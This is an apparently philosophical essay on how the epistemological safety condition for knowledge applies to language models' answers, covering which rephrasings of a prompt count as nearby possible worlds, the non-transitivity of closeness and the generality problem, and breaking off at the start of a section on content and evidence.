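# Which prompt variations count as nearby possible worlds for a language model

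## Safety, nearby worlds and prompts

According to the safety condition in epistemology, a true belief is knowledge only if it could not easily have been false. Its best-known defenders, Ernest Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard, developed it with people in mind. With a large language model, a small change to the prompt sometimes turns a right answer into a wrong one, so anyone who applies the condition to a model has to decide which changes are small enough for the wrong answer to count against knowledge.

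Suppose a user asks a model "What is the capital of Australia?" and it answers Canberra, but it would have answered Sydney if the user had typed "Which city serves as Australia's capital?" Did the model know that the capital is Canberra when it answered Canberra?

Real models do fail like this. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) reworded 9,912 questions that OpenAI's GPT-5 (since superseded) had answered correctly, and asked it again. The questions came from PopQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. A single rewording produced a wrong answer for 7.3% of the questions, and at least one of five rewordings did so for 13.3%. The rewordings came from a small language model trained with rewards for finding wordings that cause errors, while another model checked that the meaning was preserved. The figures are therefore good evidence that such wordings exist, but they don't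 reliably indicate how often an ordinary user would hit on one.

Yu and colleagues suggest that a model in this position may well possess the fact but fail to produce it reliably. The safety condition gives a reason to doubt that, because the model may have been right only because the user's wording was lucky.

### Luck and possible worlds

Philosophers describe what might have happened in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have gone. A nearby world is a way things could easily have gone, similar enough to the actual case that an error there counts against knowledge. (Accounts of what makes a world close differ a good deal.)

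In Bertrand Russell's stopped clock example, someone looks at a clock that reads twelve and correctly concludes that it is twelve o'clock, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. The person has decent grounds for this true belief, yet hardly anyone would call it knowledge. Safety theorists explain this by pointing to a world very like ours in which the person looks at the clock a minute earlier, forms the same belief and is wrong.

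According to the standard formula, which Zhao gives in *A Dilemma for Globalized Safety*, a person's belief that p, formed on some basis, is safe just in case p is true in every nearby world where that person believes p on the same basis. Many writers use "method" instead of "basis", as this report does from here on. Sensitivity, an older rival to safety, requires that the person not believe p by the same method in the closest world where p is false.

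Safety theorists disagree about how much error to tolerate. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, Williamson and Sosa allow no false belief in any close world, whereas Pritchard allows a few as long as none is in the closest worlds.

Most of them agree that safety is not enough for knowledge. Ball (2016), in *Knowledge, Safety, and Questions*, imagines a man in a maximum-security prison who takes a fair coin for an oracle. The coin lands tails, and he concludes that he will still be in prison tomorrow night. He could not easily have been wrong, because the prison is so secure, but he does not know that he will be there, because he based his belief on a coin toss.

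The claim that knowledge requires safety is more contentious. Vandenburgh, in *A Causal Safety Criterion for Knowledge*, retells a case of Juan Comesaña's. Andy is giving a party and does not want John there, so he asks Judy, who is handing out the invitations, to warn him if she tells John the address, in which case he will move the party. John introduces himself to Judy as Jack, so she tells him the address and does not warn Andy. John seems to know where the party is, although he would have ended up with a false belief if he had introduced himself as John. If that verdict is right, some unsafe beliefs are knowledge, and a wrong answer under another wording would not settle whether the model knew about Canberra. The discussion below therefore assumes that knowledge requires safety and considers what a model would need to meet that requirement.

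### What a model believes

From here on, a model's "belief" is whatever it asserts in answer to a question. If it answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia, then it believes, in this sense, that Sydney is the capital, regardless of what is going on inside it.

This is a working assumption, and there are serious alternatives. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that unified criteria for belief in language models remain underdeveloped. *Defining Knowledge* (2024), which adapts philosophers' definitions to models, links belief to high confidence in a proposition relative to its alternatives. It also discusses the philosopher Crispin Sartwell's view that a belief must fit within a coherent system of other beliefs, which rules out guesses. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies,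 Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) depart further from the working assumption by setting assertions aside. They train a classifier on a model's internal representations to sort statements into true, false and neither, and they treat the model as believing the statements classified as true. One of their reasons is that a model's answers can shift with the wording of the prompt.

On an approach like theirs, the model in the invented case might believe that the answer is Canberra under both wordings and merely misreport it under the second. A misreport is not a false belief, so it would not affect the safety of the original belief. The working assumption excludes that reading by stipulation. The assumption is useful because answers are what users receive and what nearly all the experiments record. Its drawback is that a guess counts as a belief as long as the model states it.

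### Why the usual formula cannot fail here

To apply the standard formula to the invented case, let p be the proposition that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Each wording the user might have chosen gives one nearby world, and the worlds differ only in that wording.

- Rewording a question does not move a capital, so p is true in all of them.
- It follows that p is true in every world where the model asserts p.
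- In the world where the model answers Sydney, it does not assert p. The formula ignores that world.

The first answer therefore counts as safe. It would also count as safe if the model had answered Sydney, Melbourne and Perth to the other wordings, or if it had been picking Australian cities at random. Every true answer passes this test, so the test can't distinguish lucky answers from the rest.

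Epistemologists encountered this problem long ago with mathematics. In an example of Pritchard's that Zhao discusses, Mathema works out 12 × 13 on a broken calculator that displays numbers at random, and correctly believes that the result is 156. Since 12 × 13 is 156 in every possible world, Mathema holds this belief falsely in none of them, so it counts as safe under the standard formula.

Beliefs in contingent truths can also be trivially safe. Hirvelä (2019), in *Global Safety*, borrows a case from John Greco in which Fred, who is colour-blind, looks at a frog and believes that it is green. All the frogs in the area are green because of their evolutionary history, and frogs of other colours could not easily have got there. Fred cannot tell green from red, but his belief is true in every nearby world where he holds it. Vandenburgh makes the general point that if p could not easily have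 been false, a belief in p is safe however badly it connects with the evidence. Canberra's status as Australia's capital is also contingent, but the researcher holds it constant in a prompt experiment, so the design itself makes safety trivial.

(The standard formula does have some force where the fact itself could easily have changed. Asked who holds some office today, a model may repeat a name that went out of date after its training data ended. That danger is real, but varying the prompt is no test for it.)

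### Counting every false answer to the question

The calculator could easily have shown 157, and Mathema would have believed it. That belief would have been false, but it concerns a different proposition from 12 × 13 = 156. The natural repair is to count false beliefs in other propositions as well, which philosophers call globalised safety. They disagree about which other propositions to count. Pritchard counts every belief that the person forms on the same basis. Williamson counts beliefs in "close" propositions on close bases, but says little about what makes propositions close. Ball counts false answers to the same question. Hirvelä counts false beliefs within the person's subject matter of inquiry if they come from the same virtuous method, which is roughly a competent and generally reliable way of finding things out.

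The choice matters a great deal for a language model. Suppose the method is "answering factual questions". If every false output of that method counted, one mistake about a minor footballer's birthplace would make the answer about Canberra unsafe, and almost no answer from any model would be safe. Hirvelä gives an example of why this is too strict. Sofia looks at a bowl in which the apples are real and all the other fruit is plastic. She could easily have been wrong about a persimmon, but she still knows that there is a bowl on the table.

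Tying safety to the question avoids this, and it suits models well. Hirvelä concedes that it can be hard to say what a person was trying to find out, but a prompt usually contains the question explicitly. Tying safety to the question also answers part of Piller's (2019) complaint, in *Beware of Safety*, that nobody has reason to care whether a particular belief stays true in nearby worlds. On Piller's view, people want right answers to the questions that interest them, whatever those answers turn out to be. From here on, globalised safety means the version tied to the question, which counts any false answer that the same method would give to that question.

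This version counts some poor performers as safe. In an example Ball discusses, Sam's broken calculator labels every number prime, and Sam enters a number that happens to be prime. He could not easily have reached a false answer about that number, because the calculator always gives the same result. A model that answered "Canberra" to every question about a capital would likewise be safe on Australia. Ball considers widening the question to "Which numbers are prime?", which would make Sam's belief unsafe, and also offers the more modest reply that safety was never supposed to be sufficient for knowledge. The modest reply is better for models, because once the question can be widened, something has to determine how far, and the footballer's birthplace would soon be included again.

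Zhao objects that attempts to globalise safety give wrong verdicts however one draws the boundary. The objection rests on two cases. In the first, Roger asks his friend Novak, who works for MI6, whether the service keeps human brains alive in vats. Novak believes that it does but, to hide this from Roger, says that it does not. Novak is mistaken, so what he says is true. Roger has a true belief by luck, yet he could not easily have been wrong about the brains. His belief is unsafe only if we also count another false belief he could easily have formed, that Novak believes what he says.

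In the second case, Stella, a creationist, teaches her pupils from good sources that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. Her school requires her to say she believes what she teaches. The pupils plausibly learn something and know it. But they too could easily have believed, falsely, that their informant believes what she tells them. Either this possible error makes both Roger's belief and the pupils' belief unsafe, or Roger's belief is safe.

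In both cases, the disputed error answers the question of whether the speaker believes the claim, not the original question about brains or human ancestry. A version of safety tied to the original question excludes both errors, so it gives the right verdict on the pupils but also calls Roger's belief safe. That is a failure if safety is supposed to catch every kind of luck, but it is tolerable if safety is only a necessary condition for knowledge, because a safe belief can still fall short of knowledge for other reasons. A model would also pass if its training text contained two errors that happened to cancel out under every wording.

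Zhao also discusses a case from Bernecker (2020). *Against global method safety* argues that globalised conditions are too restrictive. Mia asks a customer in a soccer bar how a match ended and hears, correctly, that it was a tie. The customers are reliable about who won, lost or tied but often get the scores wrong. Mia knows that the match was a tie, although the customer could easily have told her a wrong score instead. Similarly, a model asked in which decade someone was born may volunteer a year that is wrong but falls in the right decade. The remedy is to call an answer false only when it conflicts with the correct answer to the question as asked. A reply of 1–1 for a match that ended 2–2 would then not count as false when the question is how the match ended, because it still implies a tie.

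### A definition for prompts

Let q be a question with correct answer a, let M be a model, and let x be the prompt in which a user actually puts q. Write M(x) for the answer that M gives to x. Write N(x) for the neighbourhood of x, meaning the set of prompts that count as nearby to it, all of which still ask q. Then:

> M's answer to x is safe if and only if M(x) = a and, with the same method throughout, M gives no false answer to q on any prompt in N(x).

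A weaker version replaces "on any prompt" with "on nearly any prompt", much as Pritchard tolerates a few errors further out. In the invented case, the answer "Canberra" is unsafe on the strict version if N(x) includes the second wording. If it doesn't, the answer "Sydney" does not affect whether "Canberra" is safe.

If a model answers "Canberra" to one wording of a question and "I don't know" to another, the second response does not make the first unsafe, because declining to answer is not giving a false answer. The same holds for people's beliefs. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone sees a car approaching and believes that a car is approaching. They could easily have been looking at a squirrel instead and formed no belief about the car, but that possibility does not make their belief unsafe.

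Accuracy scores and safety can differ widely in how they treat refusals. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) grade answers to factual questions as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A question adds to their strictest score only if the model answers every wording correctly, so a single refusal loses it. They also tried having models write their own rewordings of a question before answering. On a sample of SimpleQA, a benchmark of hard factual questions, this raised the share of correct answers by GPT-3.5-turbo, an old OpenAI model, from 9.2% to 12.3%, and the share of incorrect answers from 39.5% to 68.2%. Accuracy improved, but the result is a warning about safety because false answers replaced many refusals.

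Under this definition, a model is safe even if it answers one wording correctly and refuses all the others, though such a model arguably doesn't know much. The share of prompts in N(x) that the model answers at all is therefore worth reporting alongside any verdict of safety.

"The same method" means at least the same model with the same settings. How finely to describe a method beyond that is the generality problem, which reliability theories of knowledge have faced for decades. Language models usually produce text by drawing each next word (or piece of a word) at random from a list of weighted candidates, so the same prompt can yield Canberra on one run and Sydney on the next. An unlucky draw surely could easily have happened, but the definition holds random sampling fixed so that M(x) is a single answer and any change in it comes from the prompt. Faghih and colleagues do this by switching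 the randomness off. In a chatbot that samples, an answer that is safe across prompts may still come out wrong on an unlucky draw.

Anyone who wants a verdict on a model still has to decide which prompts belong in N(x), because the choice strongly affects how many answers count as unsafe. Suppose that each of GPT-5's wrong answers to a rewording was a false answer and not a refusal. If the neighbourhood contains the original prompt and one of the rewordings, about 725 of GPT-5's 9,912 correct answers are unsafe on the strict version. With five rewordings, about 1,320 are unsafe. Yu and colleagues also trained a larger model to write the rewordings, and with five of those the number rises to about 1,750. GPT-5 and its original answers are the same in all three counts. Philosophers have not been much help in choosing between such neighbourhoods. Whiting (2018), in *Knowledge, justification,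 and (a sort of) safe belief*, cites Peter Baumann's complaint that safety theorists usually do not even ask what determines closeness.

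## What makes a world close

Safety theorists who ask what makes a world close usually start from David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if something had been different. Lewis ranks possible worlds by their overall similarity to the actual world. For him, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true, roughly, if some world where A and C both hold is more similar to ours than any world where A holds without C.

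Lewis concluded that we have to start from counterfactuals whose truth or falsity we are sure of and look for a ranking of worlds that fits them, because everyday similarity can give the wrong answer. Most people accept, for example, that if Richard Nixon had pressed the nuclear button in his last days as president, there would have been a nuclear holocaust. But a world where he presses the button, a wire fails and life goes on is much more like ours than a world in ruins. By everyday standards, the nearest button-pressing world therefore contains no holocaust, which would make the claim false. Bogardus (2012), in *Knowledge Under Threat*, recommends the same procedure for safety. We should first ask whether a belief formed in this way would have been true, and only then draw conclusions about which worlds are close.

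If Lewis and Bogardus are right, a measure of how alike two prompts are is worth using only if it gives the right results in clear cases. Because a computer can compare two strings of text in a fraction of a second, it is tempting to choose a measure first and then use it to decide which prompts are close.

### Why safety needs its own ranking

Safety theorists can't use Lewis's ranking unchanged, because it makes our own world the closest to ours. If someone believes p and p is true, the conditional "if she believed p, p would be true" is then automatically true. Sosa once stated safety as this conditional, and on Lewis's semantics even the person looking at the stopped clock satisfies it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sosa follows Robert Nozick in rejecting this part of Lewis's theory. On their reading, the conditional amounts to the standard formula.

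When we evaluate a counterfactual, we normally keep history as it was up to the moment in question, but this causes problems when we judge which worlds are close. The encyclopedia describes Sally, who walks into a showroom and sees red shoes under red lights. She does not know that the shoes are red if the owner could easily have put out white ones, but a world where he did so has a different past from ours. If close worlds had to share our whole past up to the moment of belief, true beliefs about the past and present would often count as safe just because worlds where they are false had been excluded.

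Nor does a shared past make a world close. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio, in *Knowledge and Objective Chance*, point out that on natural readings of quantum physics a dropped marble has a tiny chance of tunnelling through the floor. If every world with a non-zero chance were close, nobody could know that a falling marble would land on the floor. (Williamson (2009), in *Probability and Danger*, likewise separates closeness from probability.)

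A prompt is already in the past when the model begins to answer it. If close worlds had to share our past, no other prompt would count as nearby and, with random sampling held fixed, every true answer would be safe. Close worlds must therefore be allowed to differ from ours at least in what the user typed.

### Sosa, Pritchard and Williamson

Sosa prefers to call a belief safe if the person would "not easily" hold it without its being true, a definition that doesn't mention possible worlds. This wording matches how people talk, but it doesn't specify what makes an error easy.

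In 2005, Pritchard required a known belief to be true "in nearly all, if not all, nearby possible worlds" where the person forms it in the same way. This condition grew out of his account of luck. An event is lucky for someone if it matters to them and happens in the actual world, but does not happen in a wide class of nearby worlds where the relevant initial conditions are the same. A person is luckier if a sniper misses them by a centimetre than by a metre, because the world where the bullet hits is closer. Dutant (2010) objects in *Two Notions Of Safety* that Pritchard's later distinction between very close worlds and other nearby ones seems only to rename the old boundary between close and distant worlds.

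Pritchard's definition is difficult to apply to a language model because the "relevant initial conditions" could include or exclude the wording of the prompt. Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia and it answers "Canberra". If the initial conditions are only that the user wants to know the capital and has the model open, then worlds where the user words the question differently are nearby. If the conditions also include the wording, those worlds are not nearby, and "Canberra" is safe regardless of how the model would have answered other wordings.

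Williamson doubts that anyone can specify closeness without already understanding what knowledge is. On his view, someone who knows something could not easily have been wrong in a similar case, but whether a case is similar enough depends partly on whether we are inclined to say that the person knows.

Bogardus objects that this is circular. We will never judge both that someone knows and that some case of error is similar enough to rule the knowledge out, because making either judgment leads us to reject the other. A counterexample to the condition would require both, so none is possible. Bogardus therefore leaves Williamson out of his discussion and attacks only the others.

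Williamson accepts the circularity and denies that it is a fault. He never meant safety as a test that someone could apply without thinking about knowledge. In a passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey, he warns, "If one tried to do that, one would very likely get it wrong." He wants safety to help us understand how knowledge is structured, and some of that understanding doesn't require a measure of closeness. For example, every case is close to itself, so a false belief is never safe. Similarly, someone who looks at a distant tree and correctly believes that it is some exact number of inches tall doesn't know its height. Human eyesight is not that precise, and the person could easily have believed the same thing of a tree one inch taller. We can see this without first settling how similarity works in general.

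The reply is reasonable as a defence of a theory of knowledge, but it is little help to anyone testing a model. Suppose a model answers "Canberra" to one wording of a question about Australia's capital and "Sydney" to another. A researcher who thinks the model knew the capital will say that the second wording is not close, while one who thinks it didn't will say that it is. Both can describe their view in Williamson's terms, which give no reason to prefer either. Epistemologists discussing people can at least start from cases like the stopped clock, where nearly everyone agrees about whether the person knows, but researchers often disagree about whether a language model knows something.

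### A family of conditions

John Hawthorne concludes that safety is a family of conditions. According to 3:16 AM's *John Hawthorne Maps Out Williamsonian Safety Conditions in Epistemology*, he treats "nearby" and "same method" as terms that can be defined in different ways, each giving a different safety condition. Philosophers who all say that knowledge requires safety may therefore agree on much less than they seem to.

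Each reading of "nearby" has problems. If closeness depends on objective chance, knowledge of the past becomes too easy, because past events already have a chance of one, and knowledge of the future becomes too hard, because all sorts of disasters have a small physical chance of happening. If it depends on danger in the looser, everyday sense, someone who believes out of sheer optimism that the lion in front of him won't attack is in no danger if the lion happens to be glued to the ground, yet his optimism doesn't seem to give him knowledge. "Could not easily have been false" has a similar problem with a man who dogmatically believes that he will die soon and, unknown to anyone, has a terminal illness without symptoms. And if closeness is direct similarity between worlds, which Hawthorne takes to be Pritchard's view, tiny differences between particles can have strange large-scale results.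 When someone drops a bag down a chute in a tall building and believes that it will soon be in the basement, there may be a world almost exactly like ours where it never arrives.

These problems are not equally serious. The optimist and the dogmatist have safe beliefs that are not knowledge, which is no objection if safety is only necessary for knowledge. The cases of the bag and the future disasters are more serious because they may imply that ordinary knowledge is unsafe.

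The definition of safety for prompts requires the same two choices. One is the neighbourhood N(x), which replaces "nearby", and the other is what counts as "with the same method throughout". An error on another prompt can be excluded by calling that prompt distant or by saying that the model answered it by a different method. Philosophers have used both arguments in debating whether knowledge requires safety.

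### Danger that has already passed

Suppose a user types "Which city serves as Australia's capital?", deletes it, and sends "What is the capital of Australia?" instead. The model answers correctly, but it would have answered the deleted version wrongly. Was its correct answer unsafe?

Bogardus's treatment of some older cases suggests that it wasn't. In another version of Comesaña's party case, a guest nearly comes disguised as the man the host wants to keep away, which would have left him with a false belief about where the party was. Bogardus argues that the guest was in danger only until he gave up the disguise. Bogardus compares the guest to someone who finds a gas mask just as poison gas comes under the door. That person nearly died but can breathe safely with the mask on.

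Bogardus argues that a real counterexample needs danger at the very moment of belief, and he constructs one. The world's most accurate clock hangs in Smith's office. Someone has left a radioactive isotope near it that may decay at any moment, and the decay will freeze the clock at 8:22. Smith always arrives between 8:20 and 8:25 and looks at the clock. Today she looks at it at 8:22, while it is still working. According to Bogardus, she knows what time it is, since the clock is excellent and nothing has gone wrong with it. Yet she could very easily have looked a minute or two later, when the clock was frozen, and formed a false belief. He concludes that knowledge does not require safety.

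If we apply his treatment of the party case to the deleted prompt, the danger ended when the user pressed send. But the same would be true of every prompt, because the wording is always settled before the model starts to answer. A model that gets a question wrong in every wording but one would then count as safe whenever a user happened to choose that wording.

I don't think Bogardus can accept this result and keep his own verdict on the ordinary stopped clock, which he calls unsafe. 

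By the time Russell looks at that clock, it is already 8:22 and the clock reads 8:22, so the danger has passed in this case too. Bogardus reaches his verdict by asking what the method would produce rather than what it did produce, which requires letting the moment of looking vary. If that can vary, then a user's choice of words can too.

Broncano-Berrocal (2014), in *Is Safety In Danger?*, defends safety at the other choice point. He agrees that Smith knows the time, but argues that her belief is safe because reading a working clock and reading a stopped one are different methods, even if they feel the same to her. What she might have believed by reading a stopped clock is then irrelevant. His rule for telling methods apart has three parts. Two methods are the same if and only if:

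- they are equally reliable for the same range of propositions and circumstances;
- they have the same kind of basis, such as vision, memory or testimony;
- the circumstances in which the person uses the second are among those in which the first is reliable.

Bogardus and Marxen (2013), in *Yes, Safety is in Danger*, reply that under this rule no method can fail because of bad circumstances. A pocket calculator is reliable on a desk but not at the bottom of the sea. Most of us would say that someone who used it in both places used one method, once in good conditions and once in bad, but under the rule they used two. The rule also has odd results for methods that are reliable nowhere, such as telling the future from curdling cheese. No circumstances satisfy the third part, so nobody can use the method twice, and a prediction that happens to come true is safe because nobody uses the same method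 in any other world.

Bogardus and Marxen consider a looser reading, on which the circumstances need only be among those that determine how reliable the method is, whether its reliability is high or low. This reading allows people to consult the cheese twice. But stopped clocks are common enough to be among the circumstances that determine how reliable clock-reading is, so Broncano-Berrocal would lose half of his defence.

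Awkward wording affects a model roughly as seawater affects the calculator. Suppose a model handles plain questions well and formal ones badly. Under Broncano-Berrocal's rule, the model answers formal questions by a different method, so its mistakes on them don't count against its answers to plain ones. The worse a model does on some kind of prompt, the less those errors matter, which is hard to accept in a test of knowledge. This objection rules out counting a method as different just because the model performs poorly, though it doesn't solve the generality problem.

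### Three orderings of prompts

The philosophical accounts suggest at least three similarity orderings for prompts:

- **Text.** A prompt is closer the fewer characters someone would have to add, delete or replace to get it from the original.
- **Meaning.** A prompt is closer the more nearly it asks the same thing.
- **Ease.** A prompt is closer the less would have had to be different for the user to send it instead.

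Similarity in text and similarity in meaning are two ways to interpret Pritchard's similarity between worlds, depending on which respects of similarity matter. Ease is closer to Sosa's "not easily". The three often agree, since swapping one common word for another changes little on any of them. They disagree on the following four alternatives to the actual prompt, "What is the capital of Iran?"

| Alternative prompt | Text | Meaning | Ease |
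|---|---|---|---|
| "What is the capital of Iraq?", typed by mistake | Very close | Far | Fairly close |
| The same question in Persian | Far | Very close | Depends on the user |
| The same question after a long pasted lease | Very far | Close | Depends on the task |
| The same question plus a short, rare string designed to cause an error | Close | Close | Far, unless someone is attacking the model |

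The typo is a serious problem for the text ordering. Iran and Iraq differ by only one letter, so the ordering ranks the prompt about Iraq closer than a harmless rewording such as "Which city is Iran's capital?" But "Baghdad" is the right answer to the question about Iraq, so it should not count against the model's answer about Iran. The requirement that every prompt in N(x) still asks q prevents this. A user who means Iran and types Iraq may well form a false belief, but the danger is to the user's belief rather than the model's answer, since the model answered the question it received.

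A Persian translation shares no letters with the English prompt, although it means the same thing. How easily the user could have sent it depends on the user. It is very close for someone in Tehran who switches between the two languages all day, and remote for someone who speaks only English. So on the ease ordering, two users could send the same prompt and get the same right answer, but the answer could be safe for only one of them.

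Whether a person's belief is safe also depends on their surroundings. In a well-known case, Henry looks at a real barn in a district full of convincing fakes. Many philosophers deny that he knows it is a barn, though he would know it in an ordinary district. A model's users are part of its surroundings, much as the fake barns are part of Henry's. This dependence on surroundings is different from the claim that the meaning of "knows" shifts with whoever is using the word. Ask Zaar (2025) argues in *Does Safety Entail Context-Sensitivity?* that someone can require safety for knowledge without accepting that claim.

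The pasted lease, which we can suppose never mentions Iran, adds tens of thousands of characters. This makes the prompt further from the original by text than "Who won the match?", which is reason enough not to use the text ordering by itself. The prompt is close by meaning, because the question is unchanged. The ordering by ease is asymmetric here, because someone who has pasted in a lease could easily have asked the question without it, but someone who sends the bare question may have no lease to paste. Hawthorne notes that "closeness" suggests a symmetric relation, whereas some of the judgements that philosophers want it to explain are not symmetric. Philosophers want to say that ordinary people know they are not brains in vats, but not that brains in vats know they are not ordinary people. An ordering by ease can allow for such asymmetries, unlike a count of changed characters.

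The rare string is a problem for ordering prompts by text or by meaning. It is short and meaningless, so both orderings place it near the original, but hardly anyone would type it. If one such string is enough to make an answer unsafe, a model that answers every real user correctly may still know very little.

Ease gives a better verdict here, but it can mean two things. Dutant distinguishes what could easily have happened in the particular circumstances from what would happen in normal variants of them. In one of his cases, Sharon sees a rock shaped like a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. There is one hidden behind the rock, and it always hides there because the rock is shaped like a sheep. The sheep could not easily have been absent, yet Sharon does not seem to know that it is there. It would have been quite normal for there to be no sheep. In another case, you pick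 up a harmless drink at a party from a tray where most glasses contain a drug that would make anyone look like your mother. You go into the next room and recognise your mother. Many people say that you know it is her, although you could easily have been hallucinating.

Both cases have counterparts among prompts. Suppose a hostile program adds the rare string to half of all prompts sent to a model, but happens to miss yours. The model could easily have made the error, but the error would not have been normal. Or suppose a hidden filter replaces every wording that the model would get wrong with one that it gets right. The model could not easily go wrong with the filter in place, but it often would in the normal situation, without the filter.

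Dutant suspects that our intuitions follow normality as a shortcut, because normal variants are easier to imagine than the real risks. When normality and real risk give different answers, he finds it plausible to go with what could really have happened, partly because that is what matters for action. It would be wrong to drive home from the party after taking a glass from that tray, however abnormal the drug. The same reasoning applies to the hostile program. People relying on the model have good reason to care about an attack that is under way, even if such attacks are unusual. On this reading, the rare string is distant in ordinary use and close during an attack.

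None of the three orderings works alone, but meaning and ease can be combined. Meaning determines which prompts still express q, and ease determines how close each of those prompts is. Text is then only a rough guide to ease, since typos usually change only a character or two. The combination still leaves open how much of the user's situation to hold fixed, and it requires a way to tell when two prompts express the same question.

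### A chain of small steps

That is harder than it looks. Consider these five prompts:

1. Who wrote Frankenstein?
2. Who created Frankenstein?
3. Who created Frankenstein's monster?
4. Who made Frankenstein's monster?
5. Who made the monster in Frankenstein?

Each prompt differs from the one before by a word or two or a change of order, and many readers would accept any neighbouring pair as rewordings of each other. They would accept 3 as a rewording of 2 because people so often call the monster "Frankenstein". But the answer to the first is Mary Shelley, and the natural answer to the last is Victor Frankenstein, the scientist in her novel.

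So closeness is not transitive. The second prompt can be close to the first, and the third to the second, without the third being close to the first. If closeness were transitive, the fifth prompt would be close to the first, and a model that correctly answered it with "Victor Frankenstein" would count as wrong about who wrote the book.

*Where Did It Come From?* (Williamson, 2022) describes the same pattern in a long row of rods. Nobody can tell any rod from its neighbours in length by eye, but anyone can see that the first and last differ. Being indistinguishable by eye is therefore not transitive, although being the same length is. Similarly, if two prompts ask exactly the same question as a third, they ask the same question as each other, but two prompts that only seem to be rewordings of a third may not. A person or model checking paraphrases can only report whether they seem to ask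 the same question. If the checker compares each new wording with the previous one, it may accept all four steps even if the question has changed, so it has to compare every wording with the original.

Even then there will be borderline cases. The second prompt could be a question about the novel or about the monster, and Williamson regards safety as vague because knowledge and reliability are vague. Each prompt also has its own neighbourhood of close wordings. A model may answer correctly throughout the first prompt's neighbourhood but give a false answer to some wording that is close only to the second. Then only its answer to the first prompt is safe, even if it answers "Mary Shelley" to both and both users were asking about the book.

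## The generality problem and the grouping of prompts

The definition of safety for prompts holds the model's method fixed. A wrong answer to another prompt therefore counts against safety only if the model used the same method for both prompts, and someone has to decide whether it did. Philosophers have argued about how to decide such questions since 1979, mostly in debates over process reliabilism.

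According to process reliabilism, a belief is justified if and only if it comes from a process that reliably produces true beliefs. Alvin Goldman, who proposed the theory, pointed out that wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation often produce false beliefs, whereas perception, memory and good reasoning usually don't. Part of the theory's appeal, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology*, is that we can understand reliability without relying on notions such as evidence or knowledge.

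Goldman also noticed a difficulty, which Richard Feldman later named the generality problem. Forming a particular belief is a single event, but only types of events have success rates, and every event belongs to countless types. *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman, 1998) describes Smith, who looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and correctly believes that there is a maple tree near the house. She forms this belief by sight, which is fairly reliable. She also forms it by judging the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction, which is generally unreliable, although here the obstruction is a window.

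Reliabilism cannot assess Smith's belief until someone picks the relevant type of process. If the type is so narrow that it contains only her belief, its success rate is 100% simply because the belief is true. If it is too broad, it includes both careful and careless judgements. Conee and Feldman add that the choice has to follow a general rule. Someone who claims that "the suitable type" of horse wins races, and identifies the suitable horses by looking up the winners, has explained nothing. The rule must also give sensible results without relying on a rival theory, as it would if it recognised only two types, belief on adequate evidence and belief on inadequate evidence. They call the prospects for such a rule "worse than bleak".

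Giving up reliabilism may not avoid the generality problem. *Why the generality problem is everybody's problem* (Bishop, 2009) argues that any plausible theory has to let people justify a belief by pointing out that they reached it through a highly reliable way of reasoning. They then have to say which way of reasoning they mean.

### One answer, several success rates

Suppose a model is asked "What is the capital of Australia?" with the options Sydney, Canberra, Melbourne and Perth, in that order, and it chooses Canberra. This single answer belongs to all of the following types, whose success rates are invented.

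| Type | Success rate (invented) |
|---|---|
| Answering questions | 72% |
| Answering geography questions | 88% |
| Answering four-option questions with the right option second | 96% |
| Answering this exact prompt, with random sampling off | 100% |

If a reliable process has to succeed at least 90% of the time, the model was reliable under the description "answered a four-option question with the right option second" and unreliable under the description "answered a geography question", though both describe the same answer.

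The 96% may also be misleading. A model that always chose the second option would score 100% on questions with the right option second, without using any information about geography. The type is a bad one because its definition includes the position of the right answer. The rate for the exact prompt is no more informative, since it can only be 100% or 0% with sampling off.

### Why safety has the same problem

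Safety theorists face the generality problem too, even though they look for errors in nearby worlds and needn't calculate a success rate. Baker-Hytch (2018) explains why in *Complexly Based Beliefs and the Generality Problem for Reliabilism*. Lizzie believes that it is raining because her trustworthy roommate Laura, who has just come in from the rain, tells her so. Lizzie very nearly checked her phone instead, and its faulty weather app is showing last week's forecast of constant rain. In some nearby worlds it is dry, and she falsely believes that it is raining because she checks the app. She still seems to know that it is raining in the actual world, so safety theorists ignore those nearby worlds on the grounds that she uses a different method in them.

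But whether her belief is safe depends on how we describe her method. If the method was trusting testimony, worlds where she asks someone less careful than Laura count too, and her belief may be unsafe. If it was trusting Laura about weather that Laura has just seen, hardly any of the worlds that count contain an error. Baker-Hytch quotes Williamson's admission that "the generality problem arises for my safety account". Williamson accepts that he too faces the question of how similar another process must be before it counts.

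Pritchard based his safety condition on his general account of luck. Wajnerman Paz (2016), in *Suerte, Seguridad y el Problema de la Generalidad*, argues that this account leaves the condition open to the generality problem. Suppose you believe something because your lawyer told you. Most lawyers where you live are unreliable, but yours is excellent. Your belief is much safer if we describe its basis as your lawyer's word than if we describe it as a lawyer's word, and the general idea of luck gives us no reason to prefer either description. Wajnerman Paz concludes that we have to look at cases of knowledge specifically, and proposes that psychologists find out which inputs and outputs the mechanism behind a belief handles.

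*Solving the Current Generality Problem* (Wallbridge, 2016) argues that limiting safety to nearby worlds does not solve the problem, because the only nearby worlds that count are those where the person uses the same method. A driver in a district full of fake barns forms unreliable beliefs about barns and perfectly reliable ones about the warning light on the dashboard. If the method is "vision", both sets of beliefs come from the same method, even though all the barns and fakes are close by.

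Since safety for prompts counts only false answers to the same question, describing the method as broadly as "answering questions" causes no problem. But a narrow description can exclude some of those false answers. Suppose the model answers "Canberra" when that option is second, but "Sydney" when Canberra is moved to fourth. The error counts if the original method was "answering four-option questions", but if it was "answering four-option questions with the right option second", the error involves a different method and "Canberra" is safe. Choosing the broader description doesn't solve the problem, because a defender of the model could still exclude the reordered prompt from N(x) as too distant.

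### Content and evidence

Philosophers have proposed several rules for picking the relevant type. They had human beings in mind, but we can try the rules on the model's answer.

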